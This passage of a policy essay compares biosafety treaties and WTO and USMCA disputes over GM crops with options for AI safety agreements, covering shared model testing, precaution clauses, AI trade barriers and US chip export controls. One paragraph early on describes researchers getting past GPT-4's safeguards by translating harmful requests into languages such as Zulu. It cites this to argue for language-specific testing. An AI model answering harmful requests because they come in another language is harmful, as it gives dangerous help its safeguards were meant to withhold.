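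The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in 2023. An international body would certify countries' regulation of AI, and participating states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Importing states would not have to test every model, and producers would face pressure before release, while downloadable models can still be controlled. But importers would have to trust the producer's own regulator, which may want its companies to succeed, and refuse valuable products if a leading producer stayed outside the system.

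Some test results also transfer poorly between countries. Annex III of the Protocol requires assessors to consider the environment that will receive an LMO, and for AI the corresponding environment includes language. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that they could often get around GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, a weakness that a test in English would have missed. By contrast, a model's ability to find flaws in widely used software varies little with the user's location, so the case for testing it once on behalf of many countries is stronger.

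States that rely on a shared test also share its mistakes. If the test misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, every one of those states has the same 20% chance of being misled. Adding a second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce the chance of missing the flaw to 4%. Having thirty national regulators repeat the same test would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. Importing states would probably be safer with two or three well-funded testing centres that used different methods, plus short local checks for language and use, than with a separate full assessment in every country. For downloadable models, the centres would have to finish testing before the upload, so importing states would need a guaranteed testing period more than a consent form.

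## Precaution clauses and how trade tribunals have treated them

Even a well-run test can leave a regulator unsure whether a product is dangerous. A precaution clause lets a state restrict the product anyway. Few governments object to this in principle, but the disputes over GM crops were about who has to produce evidence, how long a restriction may last and whether its cost matters.

### The wording of four clauses

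The best-known precaution clause is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The principle does not require governments to ban anything. States are to apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", so the standard is lower for poor countries.

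The Cartagena Protocol's two precaution clauses, Article 10.6 for seed and Article 11.8 for grain, drop two limits found in the Rio Declaration. The possible harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the response need not be cost-effective. Insufficient scientific knowledge about the extent of the potential harm "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision to avoid or minimise it.

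Article 10.6, on seed, and Article 11.8, on grain, have almost the same wording but belong to different procedures. Under the text published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a state importing seed can bill the notifying company for a risk assessment. Grain has no notifying company to bill, so Article 11.8 gives a government without laboratories less practical help than Article 10.6 does.

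The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement (for "sanitary and phytosanitary"), starts from the opposite position. A restriction needs sufficient scientific evidence (Article 2.2) and a risk assessment (Article 5.1). If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7, which Lang (2008) quotes in full, allows a state to restrict a product provisionally on the basis of "available pertinent information". The state must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable period.

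Lang calls Article 5.7 an "exemption", following the careful wording of the WTO's Appellate Body. Lawyers still disagree about whether the article is an exception or a right, which affects who has the burden of proof. A government that relies on an exception normally has to prove that it qualifies, but if Article 5.7 is a right, the exporting country has to prove that the importer broke the article's conditions.

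| Clause | Who has to produce evidence | Must the restriction be provisional? | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Not specified | No | Yes, measures must be cost-effective |
| Protocol, Article 10.6 (seed) | The importing state, which may pass the work and the bill to the exporter | No, but the exporter can request a review | Not mentioned |
| Protocol, Article 11.8 (grain) | The importing state, under its own law | No | Not mentioned |
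| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | The importing state must have some information and look for more; the burden in a dispute is contested | Yes | Not in this article, but other articles bar measures that restrict trade more than required |

Annex III of the Protocol sensibly adds that a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. Exporters therefore cannot present a gap in the research as proof of safety, nor can importers present it as proof of danger.

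### A preamble that points both ways

The compromise in the Protocol's preamble does not clearly settle which rules a state must follow if it belongs to both the Protocol and the WTO and the two conflict. One clause leaves existing obligations unchanged, and the next provides that this does not subordinate the Protocol to them.

Each side could quote the sentence it preferred. In the EC–Biotech case, described below, the United States and Canada both relied on the first sentence, which the United States called clear and unequivocal. But the second sentence would have no purpose if the first settled everything.

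The two sentences make sense together if the Protocol guides how judges read trade law without replacing it. For example, the phrase "undue delay" in the SPS Agreement is vague, and a panel could use the Protocol's deadlines for import decisions to judge how long is too long. This would take the Protocol into account without changing a trade obligation.

This reading would still give importers limited protection, because the Protocol's precaution clauses allow a state to refuse GM maize on incomplete evidence but do not require it to. If WTO rules forbid the refusal, the state can obey both treaties by letting the maize in. If a clause instead required states to refuse in certain cases, the treaties would conflict, and a tribunal would have to decide which prevails.

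### The complaint against Europe

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina began the WTO case known as EC–Biotech. They challenged three kinds of measure. The first was a general moratorium, under which, they said, the EU had approved no GM products since October 1998. The others were delays in approving 27 specific products, and bans by individual member states, including Austria, on GM products that the EU had already approved.

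The dispute also mattered outside Europe. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products and impede research. The EU replied that it was defending every WTO member's right to assess such products carefully before they reached the market.

The panel needed more than three years from the first complaint. It published its report in September 2006, and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary by the US trade representative's office, sets out the main findings:

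- **The moratorium.** The EU denied that it existed. The panel found that it did, from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it caused undue delay.
- **The 27 products.** The EU had unduly delayed its procedures for 24 of them.
- **The national bans.** All of them broke the SPS Agreement because none relied on a proper risk assessment.

The EU lost on the first two points because of procedure. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the panel treated the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions, and therefore not as a food or health measure that needed a scientific basis. The panel did not rule that GM crops were safe. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing on the interim ruling, noted that the EU had to finish considering the delayed products but did not have to approve them.

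The panel's finding on national bans was more damaging to precaution. Member states could not rely on Article 5.7 because the panel saw no sign that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these products and found them acceptable, so its lawyers had to defend the bans by casting doubt on the committees' work.

This interpretation makes Article 5.7 narrower than it looks. The article covers cases in which scientists cannot carry out a risk assessment, but it gives little help to a government that has an assessment but distrusts it. Much of the public argument about GM food was over whether to trust existing assessments.

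### Why the panel set the Protocol aside

The EU asked the panel to read WTO law in light of the Cartagena Protocol. A general rule on interpreting treaties, Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, requires judges to consider other international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel therefore had to decide who "the parties" were.

The panel decided that the phrase meant all the parties to the treaty under interpretation, which in this case was every WTO member. It noted in its report that, among the complainants, the United States had not signed the Protocol, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it. The panel therefore did not have to take the Protocol into account. It saw no reason why a state would agree to let treaties it had rejected affect the meaning of one it had accepted.

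The point about consent is fair, but the panel's reading has an odd consequence. The WTO had about 150 members at the time, and even if all but one had joined an environmental treaty, a panel would have had no duty to consider it. The panel did not decide what should happen if every state in a dispute had joined the other treaty. It also said that it could consult treaties informally, as it would a dictionary, but it did not find the Protocol's provisions necessary or appropriate for this purpose.

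The EU also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law, binding even on states that never signed the Protocol. It cited laws in Australia, Switzerland and New Zealand, and decisions of India's Supreme Court. The United States answered that precaution had no single agreed wording and was therefore an "approach", not a principle. The panel observed that no international court had settled the question and declined to do so itself. The Appellate Body had also declined to settle it in 1998, but added that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where a risk could cause irreversible damage to human health.

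Even if the panel had applied the Protocol, it probably would not have saved the EU's moratorium. Article 10.6 protects a state that takes a decision under uncertainty, but the EU had avoided taking decisions for about four years. The Protocol lets an importing state extend its deadline, but only by a defined period. The national bans would have been easier to defend because Article 12 lets a state change a decision when new scientific information appears, though the member states would still have needed to show that they had such information.

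### What changed in Europe

The EU did not appeal. It had already adopted stricter rules on approval, labelling and traceability, and had begun approving GM products again in 2004, two years before the ruling. The case may have sped up these changes, but the ruling itself contributed little, because member states had always described the moratorium as a pause until better rules were ready.

The EU had until November 2007 to comply, a deadline later extended to January 2008. The United States then asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected, and in February 2008 both sides asked the arbitrator to suspend work. Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks about approvals. USTR still lists the American case as pending.

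A 2015 change in EU law lets member states ban the growing of GM crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects, without disputing the EU's safety assessment. More than half of them have done so. Many of these governments' objections were never mainly about toxicology, and the change let them give their actual reasons instead of the safety arguments that had failed at the WTO. The law covers only cultivation, and the EU still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

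### Mexico's GM corn decree

Farmers first domesticated maize in Mexico, and Mexicans eat far more of it than most people do. In February 2023 a presidential decree banned GM corn in tortillas and dough and ordered a gradual end, with no set date, to its use in animal feed and other food. The United States challenged the decree under the USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

The panel ruled on 20 December 2024, and the United States won all seven of its claims. According to an excerpt published by CBAN (2024), a Canadian campaign group, the panel found that Mexico had based its measures neither on relevant international standards nor on an appropriate risk assessment. Mexico had submitted a database of scientific material, but the panel considered that a collection of studies was not a risk assessment, because nobody had identified the hazards, estimated people's exposure to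 them or analysed the studies' combined findings.

Mexico pointed out that its GM corn imports had risen since the decree. The panel replied that the treaty did not require proof of lost trade, as Export Compliance Daily's *USMCA Dispute Panel Rules Against Mexico's GMO Corn Decree* (2024) reports. The panel also counted the undated plan for animal feed as a measure, because such plans send a signal to the market. A government that announces a future precaution may therefore have to justify it before it takes effect. This arguably goes further than WTO law, which covers measures that a government "applies".

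The panel did accept that Mexico was acting in good faith on genuine concerns, and suggested that Mexico address them through a risk assessment. Mexico had also claimed the right to tolerate no risk from GM corn. The panel allowed it to choose that level of protection, provided that an appropriate risk assessment supported the measure.

This last point fits the distinction between risk tolerance and risk estimates. In the earlier formula, trade law leaves *t*, the expected harm a state will accept per unit of benefit, largely to the state. But it requires evidence for *p* and *L*, the probability and size of the harm. A government may therefore be as cautious as it likes about a danger it can document. Producing that evidence is mostly an administrative burden for a wealthy state, but a state with few toxicologists may be unable to defend a tolerance that it is legally free to choose.

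Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but said the government would respect it, Opportimes reported. Mexico had 45 days to comply, and in early February 2025 it declared the disputed provisions to be without effect. The US Trade Representative welcomed this in *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*, which put US corn exports to Mexico at $5.6 billion in 2024.

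The following month Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM corn. The panel had not ruled on planting, and American exporters had very little at stake in it because they sell grain to Mexico rather than grow corn there. Mexico thus gave way only on the issue where the United States had billions of dollars at stake. The planting ban also addresses the better-documented worry that modified genes could spread into traditional varieties.

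### The case for precaution

Irreversibility is the main reason to act before the evidence is complete. As an invented example, suppose a product is worth 10 a year for ten years and has a 10% chance of being harmful. A one-year test would show whether it is harmful.

| Situation | Approve now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is 500 and nobody can stop it | 50 | 81 |
| The harm is 50, and a recall after a year ends it | 86 | 81 |
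| The harm is 500 and nobody can stop it, but the test reveals nothing and the state then approves | 50 | 40 |

In the first row, approving now has an expected value of 90% × 100 + 10% × (100 − 500) = 50. Waiting gives up 10 but lets the state reject the product if it turns out to be harmful, so its expected value is 90% × 90 = 81. Waiting is better even though approving now also has a positive expected value. In the second row, the state can correct its mistake, so approving now is slightly better.

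Supporters of precaution tend to neglect the third row. A delay has value because of what people learn during it. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement reflects this by obliging a cautious state to look for evidence, while the Protocol's clauses impose no such duty. The European moratorium gave legislators time to pass new laws, but a pause for legislation does not by itself make the science clearer.

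Developers know their products best and have a financial interest in having them judged safe. In the 2025 review *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, Wang therefore argues for reversing the burden of proof, so that developers have to show that a product is acceptably safe. Wang contrasts this with the "proactionary principle", whose supporters presume that a new technology is safe and beneficial until someone proves otherwise. That presumption gives companies a reason not to run tests that might reveal a danger.

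One objection to reversing the burden of proof is that the company will also produce the evidence, and may design its studies to get the result it wants. Reversing the burden therefore works only if someone else chooses the tests or can repeat them. The objection doesn't rule out making developers pay for the testing.

### The case against precaution

No experiment can prove that a product will never do harm. A government that demands proof of safety can therefore always ask for another study, and a precaution clause without further conditions sets no point at which it must stop. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that regulation also carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both the product and its restriction and gives no guidance.

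Sunstein is right about the strong version. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower one, for cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Wang adds that the strength of a measure should be proportionate to the level of risk. Whether Gardiner's last condition is met depends on who is choosing, because a hungry country may care a great deal about slightly cheaper maize, while a rich importer may care little.

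Delay can cause severe harm. Scientists developed Golden Rice, a GM rice that supplies a source of vitamin A, to prevent blindness and death among poor children. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in approving it had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million life years in India alone over the previous decade. Their estimate assumes that the rice would have been ready and that people would have eaten it, and breeders had trouble getting good yields from the early lines. But even a tenth of that loss would be serious, and a risk assessment that considered only the dangers of planting would omit it.

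Precaution can also hide protectionism. Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration says environmental measures should not be "a disguised restriction on international trade". A natural safeguard is to check whether the state treats domestic products the same way. In EC–Biotech, Argentina argued that Europe treated imported GM products unfairly. The panel rejected this claim because Argentina had not shown that the products' foreign origin explained the treatment.

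Equal treatment of domestic and foreign products is a limited test of a state's motives, because a country can restrict an industry it does not have without hurting its own producers. European farmers grew very little GM maize, and Mexican farmers grew none commercially. A state's conduct during a restriction is probably better evidence. A cautious government would fund studies and say what result would change its mind, while a protectionist one would have little reason to do either.

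### What AI rules do about uncertain risk

AI developers already face incomplete evidence. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the developers that added safeguards against biological misuse without proof that their models were dangerous. No treaty required the safeguards, and both companies still released their models.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing precaution into law. The AI Act's computing threshold applies before anyone has shown that a model can do harm. If a developer denies that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, it must give the European Commission "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so the burden of proof shifts to the developer. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explicitly cites the precautionary principle and calls for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

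The Act requires more evidence when the Commission wants to intervene. The Commission can ask for extra safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can restrict or recall a model under a vaguer condition, that doing so is necessary and appropriate. The EU thus requires paperwork and testing as a precaution, but applies something closer to an evidence rule when imposing safeguards. This division seems reasonable, since an unnecessary test does much less damage than an unnecessary ban.

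California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, also applies to developers on the basis of computing power. Developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law does not let the state stop a release because a test was inconclusive. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June, which would have barred the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated a version without that ban.

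**China's and Vietnam's** procedures before launch are precautionary too, since neither government has to prove harm first.

The international texts of 2026 contain much less on precaution. The testing demanded in the Nordic call is precautionary in one sense, because it would apply to every frontier model, including harmless ones. But the call doesn't specify what a state may do if the result is unclear, which is the question that divided the GM negotiators. The proposed meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold has the same gap, because it is unclear whether a possible crossing would be enough to trigger the meeting.

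### AI rules as trade barriers

American officials have attacked foreign technology rules in much the same terms they used against European GM rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory with tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips. That December the US trade representative named the French developer Mistral among European companies that could face restrictions in response to EU rules.

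Most of these threats concerned digital taxes, competition law and rules on online platforms, so they are weaker evidence of hostility to AI safety testing itself. Still, a government considering a testing rule for American models has to take them into account. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act that cover high-risk systems. American pressure was at most one reason, since European companies had also lobbied for a delay and the technical standards were late. China has made the same kind of complaint about its rivals' restrictions.

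No WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI safety law, and the GM precedents would apply only loosely. The SPS Agreement covers pests, diseases and contaminants in food, so its requirement for a risk assessment would not apply to a chatbot. Rules on physical products containing AI would probably come under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary and treats scientific information as one relevant consideration among others. An online model is more like a service, and governments can defend restrictions on services as necessary to protect life, health or public order, or on grounds of national security. On paper, a cautious state therefore has more freedom to restrict AI than it had to restrict GM maize.

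Some newer trade agreements limit that freedom. The USMCA forbids its members to demand access to a program's source code as a condition of sale, though a regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation or examination. It is unclear whether a routine safety test before release would qualify, or whether the numbers that make up a trained model count as source code.

The lack of a working tribunal may matter more than the wording of a precaution clause. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Mexico lost its case, but three panellists read its evidence and accepted that it had acted in good faith. A small state that restricts an American or Chinese AI model may face a tariff threat without getting a hearing.

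### Two clauses and one inconclusive test

An AI agreement could copy either model. The first clause below follows the Protocol, and the second follows Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement.

> **Clause A.** A party may refuse or restrict a frontier AI model if scientific uncertainty remains about whether the model could cause serious harm in its territory. The party may require the developer to carry out and pay for further tests. It shall review its decision if the developer presents new evidence.

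> **Clause B.** A party shall base any restriction on a frontier AI model on an assessment that shows a likelihood of serious harm. If the evidence is insufficient for such an assessment, the party may restrict the model for up to 90 days on the basis of available test results. It shall seek the missing evidence, and the restriction shall lapse unless an assessment supports it.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model in a country that has no AI industry. Its testers gave 80 people without scientific training a harmless task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Of the 40 who could use the model, 14 succeeded (35%), compared with 8 of the 40 who worked without it (20%).

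The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +34 points. The model could give no help, or it could more than double a novice's chances. Four times as many participants would halve the width of the interval. If the difference stayed at 15 points, the interval would then run from about 5 to 25, and the testers could be fairly confident that the model helps.

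Under Clause A, the state can refuse the model today and tell the developer to run the larger trial. If that trial finds no effect, the state has to review its decision but does not have to reverse it. The clause would be fairer to the developer if the state had to say, when it refused, what result would be enough to reverse the decision, for instance an interval whose upper end is below 10 points.

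Under Clause B, the state cannot ban the model permanently, because the assessment does not yet show that harm is likely. It can restrict the model for 90 days while it looks for better evidence. But recruiting 320 people and supervising the work could easily take five months. The restriction would then lapse before the results arrived, and a developer that was slow to provide access would benefit from its own delay. The Protocol addresses this by not counting the days an importing state spends waiting for information towards its deadline.

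Clause B has another weakness, which EC–Biotech exposed. Suppose the regulator in the developer's home country reviews the results from the same 80 people and concludes that the model is acceptable. The developer can argue that because an assessment exists, the evidence is sufficient and the provisional restriction is illegal. The drafters would need to add that evidence counts as insufficient when a test is inconclusive or when competent assessors disagree and give reasons.

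Producer states would probably favour Clause B, and importers with little testing capacity would favour Clause A. The clauses would be much more similar if A named a target result and B defined insufficient evidence and had a time limit that pauses. The main remaining difference would be that, if the larger trial is also inconclusive, A allows the state to keep refusing the model, while B requires the state to let it in.

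Clause B's result is tolerable for an online service. The developer can limit the model's output on biology, watch for misuse and withdraw the service if something goes wrong, which puts the case in the second row of the earlier table. Downloadable weights belong in the first row because nobody can recall them. An agreement could therefore apply Clause B to services and Clause A to the release of weights. The home government would then block the upload until the developer had met the named target, and would bear most of the commercial cost of a precaution that mainly protected people in other countries.

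## Access to the technology as a reason to join or refuse

A state gives up little by being cautious about a technology from which it had little to gain. Many countries were in this position with GM crops, because most of the extra income went to the farmers who planted them, and most of the planting took place in a few exporting states. Frontier AI could be useful almost everywhere, including in countries that will never build it. An offer of access might therefore persuade a government to sign a safety agreement, and fear of losing access might deter it from regulating.

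### Who gained from GM crops

Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton. The studies used farm surveys or field trials and reported yields, pesticide use or profits. The table shows the average difference between GM and ordinary crops, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
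|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% (16 to 27) | +25% (18 to 31) | +9% (2 to 17) |
| Pesticide quantity | −37% (−48 to −26) | −42% (−52 to −31) | +2% (−20 to +25) |
| Farmer profit | +68% (46 to 90) | +69% (46 to 91) | +64% (−25 to +153) |

Profit here means revenue minus variable costs, including the higher price of GM seed, for a given area of land. Yields rose because pests destroyed less of the crop, which helps explain why the gains were larger in the tropics. After allowing for other differences between the studies, yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones, and profit gains were 60 points higher. The results for herbicide-tolerant crops are much weaker. These crops did not clearly reduce the quantity of pesticide used, and only nine datasets covered their effect on profits, too few to rule out a loss.

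Klümper and Qaim found that industry funding had no significant effect on reported yields, although critics of such research often suspect companies of paying for favourable results. They could not run the same check on profits, because fewer than five of the profit results came from studies that named an industry funder. Many of the original studies left out their sample sizes, so they could not give larger studies more weight in their averages.

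Simple comparisons can also overstate the benefit of new seed, because better farmers often adopt it first. Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim addressed this in 2012 by following the same Indian cotton farmers over several years, and still found that Bt cotton raised yields by 24% and profits by 50%. But when Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone examined two decades of Indian cotton data in 2020, they attributed more of the rise in yields to fertiliser. They also found that farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived, partly because one major pest had become resistant to the crop. Both findings could be right if the early gains later shrank. The meta-analysis would have missed much of such a decline because its search ended in March 2014.

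The gains were also concentrated in a few countries. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops added $384.9 billion to farm incomes over that period, of which developing countries received 52%. The United States received $165 billion, six South American countries $117.9 billion, and cotton farmers in China and India $66.5 billion, together about 91% of the total.

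Brookes works for a consultancy and chooses which studies best represent each country, so the total depends on his judgement. The total also adds dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation, and does not separately count what importing countries saved on cheaper grain and animal feed. But the distribution is hard to dispute, since countries that planted almost no GM crops could not have earned much from them. The distribution also fits the coalitions in the Cartagena talks, where Argentina and Uruguay sided with the United States and most African governments did not.

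### Patents and seed prices

A patent lets a company stop others from selling its GM seed without permission, usually for about 20 years. The company can then charge a premium, up to roughly what the farmer expects to gain. Suppose a GM seed saves a farmer $100 per hectare in lost crops and spraying. If it costs $24 more than ordinary seed, the farmer keeps $76 and the seed companies and their distributors share the other $24.

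Brookes reports that the seed supply chain received an average of 24% of the total gain worldwide, with 29% in developed countries and 19% in developing ones. He also reports that farmers earned $4.17 for each extra dollar they spent on GM seed, but this appears to include the dollar itself, since a 76–24 split between farmers and the supply chain gives a net return of about $3.17.

Brookes attributes the lower share in developing countries partly to weaker patent protection. In Argentina, for example, Monsanto had no patent on its Roundup-ready soybeans, and farmers could save seed from one harvest and plant it the next year. Monsanto tried to use its European patent against soy meal imported from Argentina, but the EU's highest court ruled against it in 2010. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a farmer could not grow new crops from patented soybeans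 without the company's permission.

Governments can also force prices down, as the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh did in 2006 when it cut the price of a packet of Bt cotton seed from about 1,600 rupees to 750. This helped farmers who wanted a seed that was already on the market, but a lower price would have done nothing for farmers who grew cassava or cowpeas, because companies had little reason to develop GM versions of those crops for people who could not pay much.

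Donated technology can fill some of that gap. Monsanto licensed an insect-resistance gene royalty-free for use in African cowpeas, and Nigeria approved the resulting crop in 2019. This was a private arrangement, however. The Cartagena Protocol gave governments that joined more control over imports, but it did not deal with patents or seed prices, so joining did not make seed cheaper.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

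In 2002 the United States offered southern Africa free maize, but the recipients had little say in whether it included GM grain. The United States gave most of its food aid as American crops, and its grain system mixed GM and non-GM maize. A government that wanted only non-GM maize had to find another donor.

More than two million Zambians needed food that year. President Levy Mwanawasa called the GM maize "poison" and sent scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States to investigate. They advised against accepting it, partly because Zambians ate maize at almost every meal, so Americans' experience with it might not show whether it was safe for them. That was a reasonable question about exposure, but it did not show that the maize was harmful, and southern Africans in neighbouring countries were already eating it.

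Zambia kept its ban even for milled maize, which could not have spread genes into local crops. This suggests the environmental argument was not decisive. Other donors helped find non-GM food, and the mass starvation some had predicted did not follow. The refusal was still a serious gamble, because the government made it before anyone could be sure enough replacement food would arrive.

Zambia's choice therefore depended on a second source of food. Without one, it would have had to accept the maize or let people go hungry, even if the Protocol, which was not yet in force, had given it a legal right to refuse.

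### Kenya's ban on GM food

Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009 and set up a regulator to assess GM products, but its cabinet banned GM food imports in November 2012. Two months earlier, a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini had reported tumours in rats that ate GM maize. The study used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain prone to tumours, and the journal retracted it in 2013.

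The Kenyan government kept the ban after the retraction, but it had not rejected the technology altogether, since it approved the growing of Bt cotton in 2019. In October 2022, during a severe drought, the new government of William Ruto ended the ban and allowed farmers to grow GM maize. The evidence against the original study was nine years old by then, but the president and the need for food had changed.

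Opponents sued, arguing among other things that the government had not properly consulted the public. One court dismissed a challenge by the Law Society of Kenya in October 2023 because it had seen no proof that GM food was harmful. The Kenyan Peasants League, a farmers' group, continued its own case, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended GM imports and planting while it considered the appeal.

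The litigation matters for international agreements because a president can accept a technology that citizens and courts later block. In 2026 Ruto also signed the Nordic call for stronger oversight of AI that doesn't widen the gap in access. His record on GM maize suggests that he may sincerely want both. But his signature doesn't settle what Kenyan courts or a later government would accept.

### European markets, health and sovereignty

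The political scientist Robert Paarlberg blamed much of Africa's resistance to GM crops on Europe. In *Starved for Science* (2008), he argued that European governments, UN programmes and campaign groups had exported strict rules to a continent that needed higher yields far more than Europe did. African officials also feared losing European customers, which Paarlberg thought exaggerated because most African exports to Europe had no GM version.

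The Kenyan case supports him on the last point. Kenya sells Europe large quantities of tea, flowers and vegetables, and importing GM maize for food would have threatened few of those sales. Zambia had somewhat more reason to worry because it exported baby corn and organic products. But South Africa approved GM crops in the 1990s and still exported far more food to Europe than either country. An unfounded fear can still affect policy, but it should weaken once governments see that countries that approved GM crops have kept their customers.

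Paarlberg's critics think he overstates European influence on African decisions. Noah Zerbe, another political scientist, pointed out in 2004 that the United States had its own interests in the food-aid dispute, including wider acceptance of GM crops. American agencies also funded biotechnology and biosafety programmes in Africa. In *Africa's Gene Revolution* (2019), Matthew Schnurr argued that many GM crops suited poor farmers badly, regardless of what European campaigners thought of them. Burkina Faso, for example, adopted Bt cotton but began to abandon it in 2015 because its shorter fibres sold for less.

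Health fears explain the start of Kenya's ban better than trade does, and Mwanawasa's language suggests they also mattered in Zambia. Sovereignty helps explain why milling and scientific reassurance did not settle either dispute. A government that cannot test a product, choose a different one or find another supplier may see refusal as the only decision left. That does not make refusal wise, but it means that offering the same product on slightly better terms may fail.

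### What states need in order to use AI

Access to AI is easier to spread than access to a GM seed industry, because people can use a chatbot without owning the computers that run it. But the practical barriers are still large. Dennis, Manning and colleagues report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

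Price also limits access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription was at least 21% of average annual income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Free versions and falling prices help individuals, but a ministry that wants to use AI in thousands of schools or clinics has to pay for much more computing.

Most leading models also work best in English. A local developer could adapt a model to Swahili or Hausa, but would need text in that language, skilled staff and specialised chips. Dennis and colleagues stress that these resources depend on one another. A donated supercomputer is of little use if nobody can maintain it or the electricity often fails.

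A few companies control the supply of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. American export rules reach far beyond the United States because the chips depend on American technology.

### American control over chips

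The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules many times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

American policy towards China then loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, or similar and weaker chips, to China, and said it would consider each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May it confirmed that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in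 China or other countries under a US arms embargo (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

A Chinese company could still rent chips in another country over the internet without importing any. One suspected case of evasion involved Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American investigators were also looking into whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

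A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires sellers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation chips can do. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

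The second part of the rule affects countries that are not under an embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the licence requirement to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore get chips for a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor would need one.

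The bureau also threatens consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and stricter licensing. These conditions concern Chinese access to chips and do not require the five countries to test AI models or join a safety agreement. The list also doesn't match the diplomatic groups of 2026. Singapore signed the Nordic call, while Brazil and Indonesia helped found the Shanghai organisation, and all three face the same requirement. The United States is thus using access as leverage, but for a purpose other than securing a safety agreement.

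The United States also wants foreigners to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), repeated a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Promoting exports is compatible with restricting access, because the United States wants Kenya, but not China, to rent American computing power. But public finance for AI exports started from a low base. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency authorised less than $8 million for them between January 2020 and September 2023.

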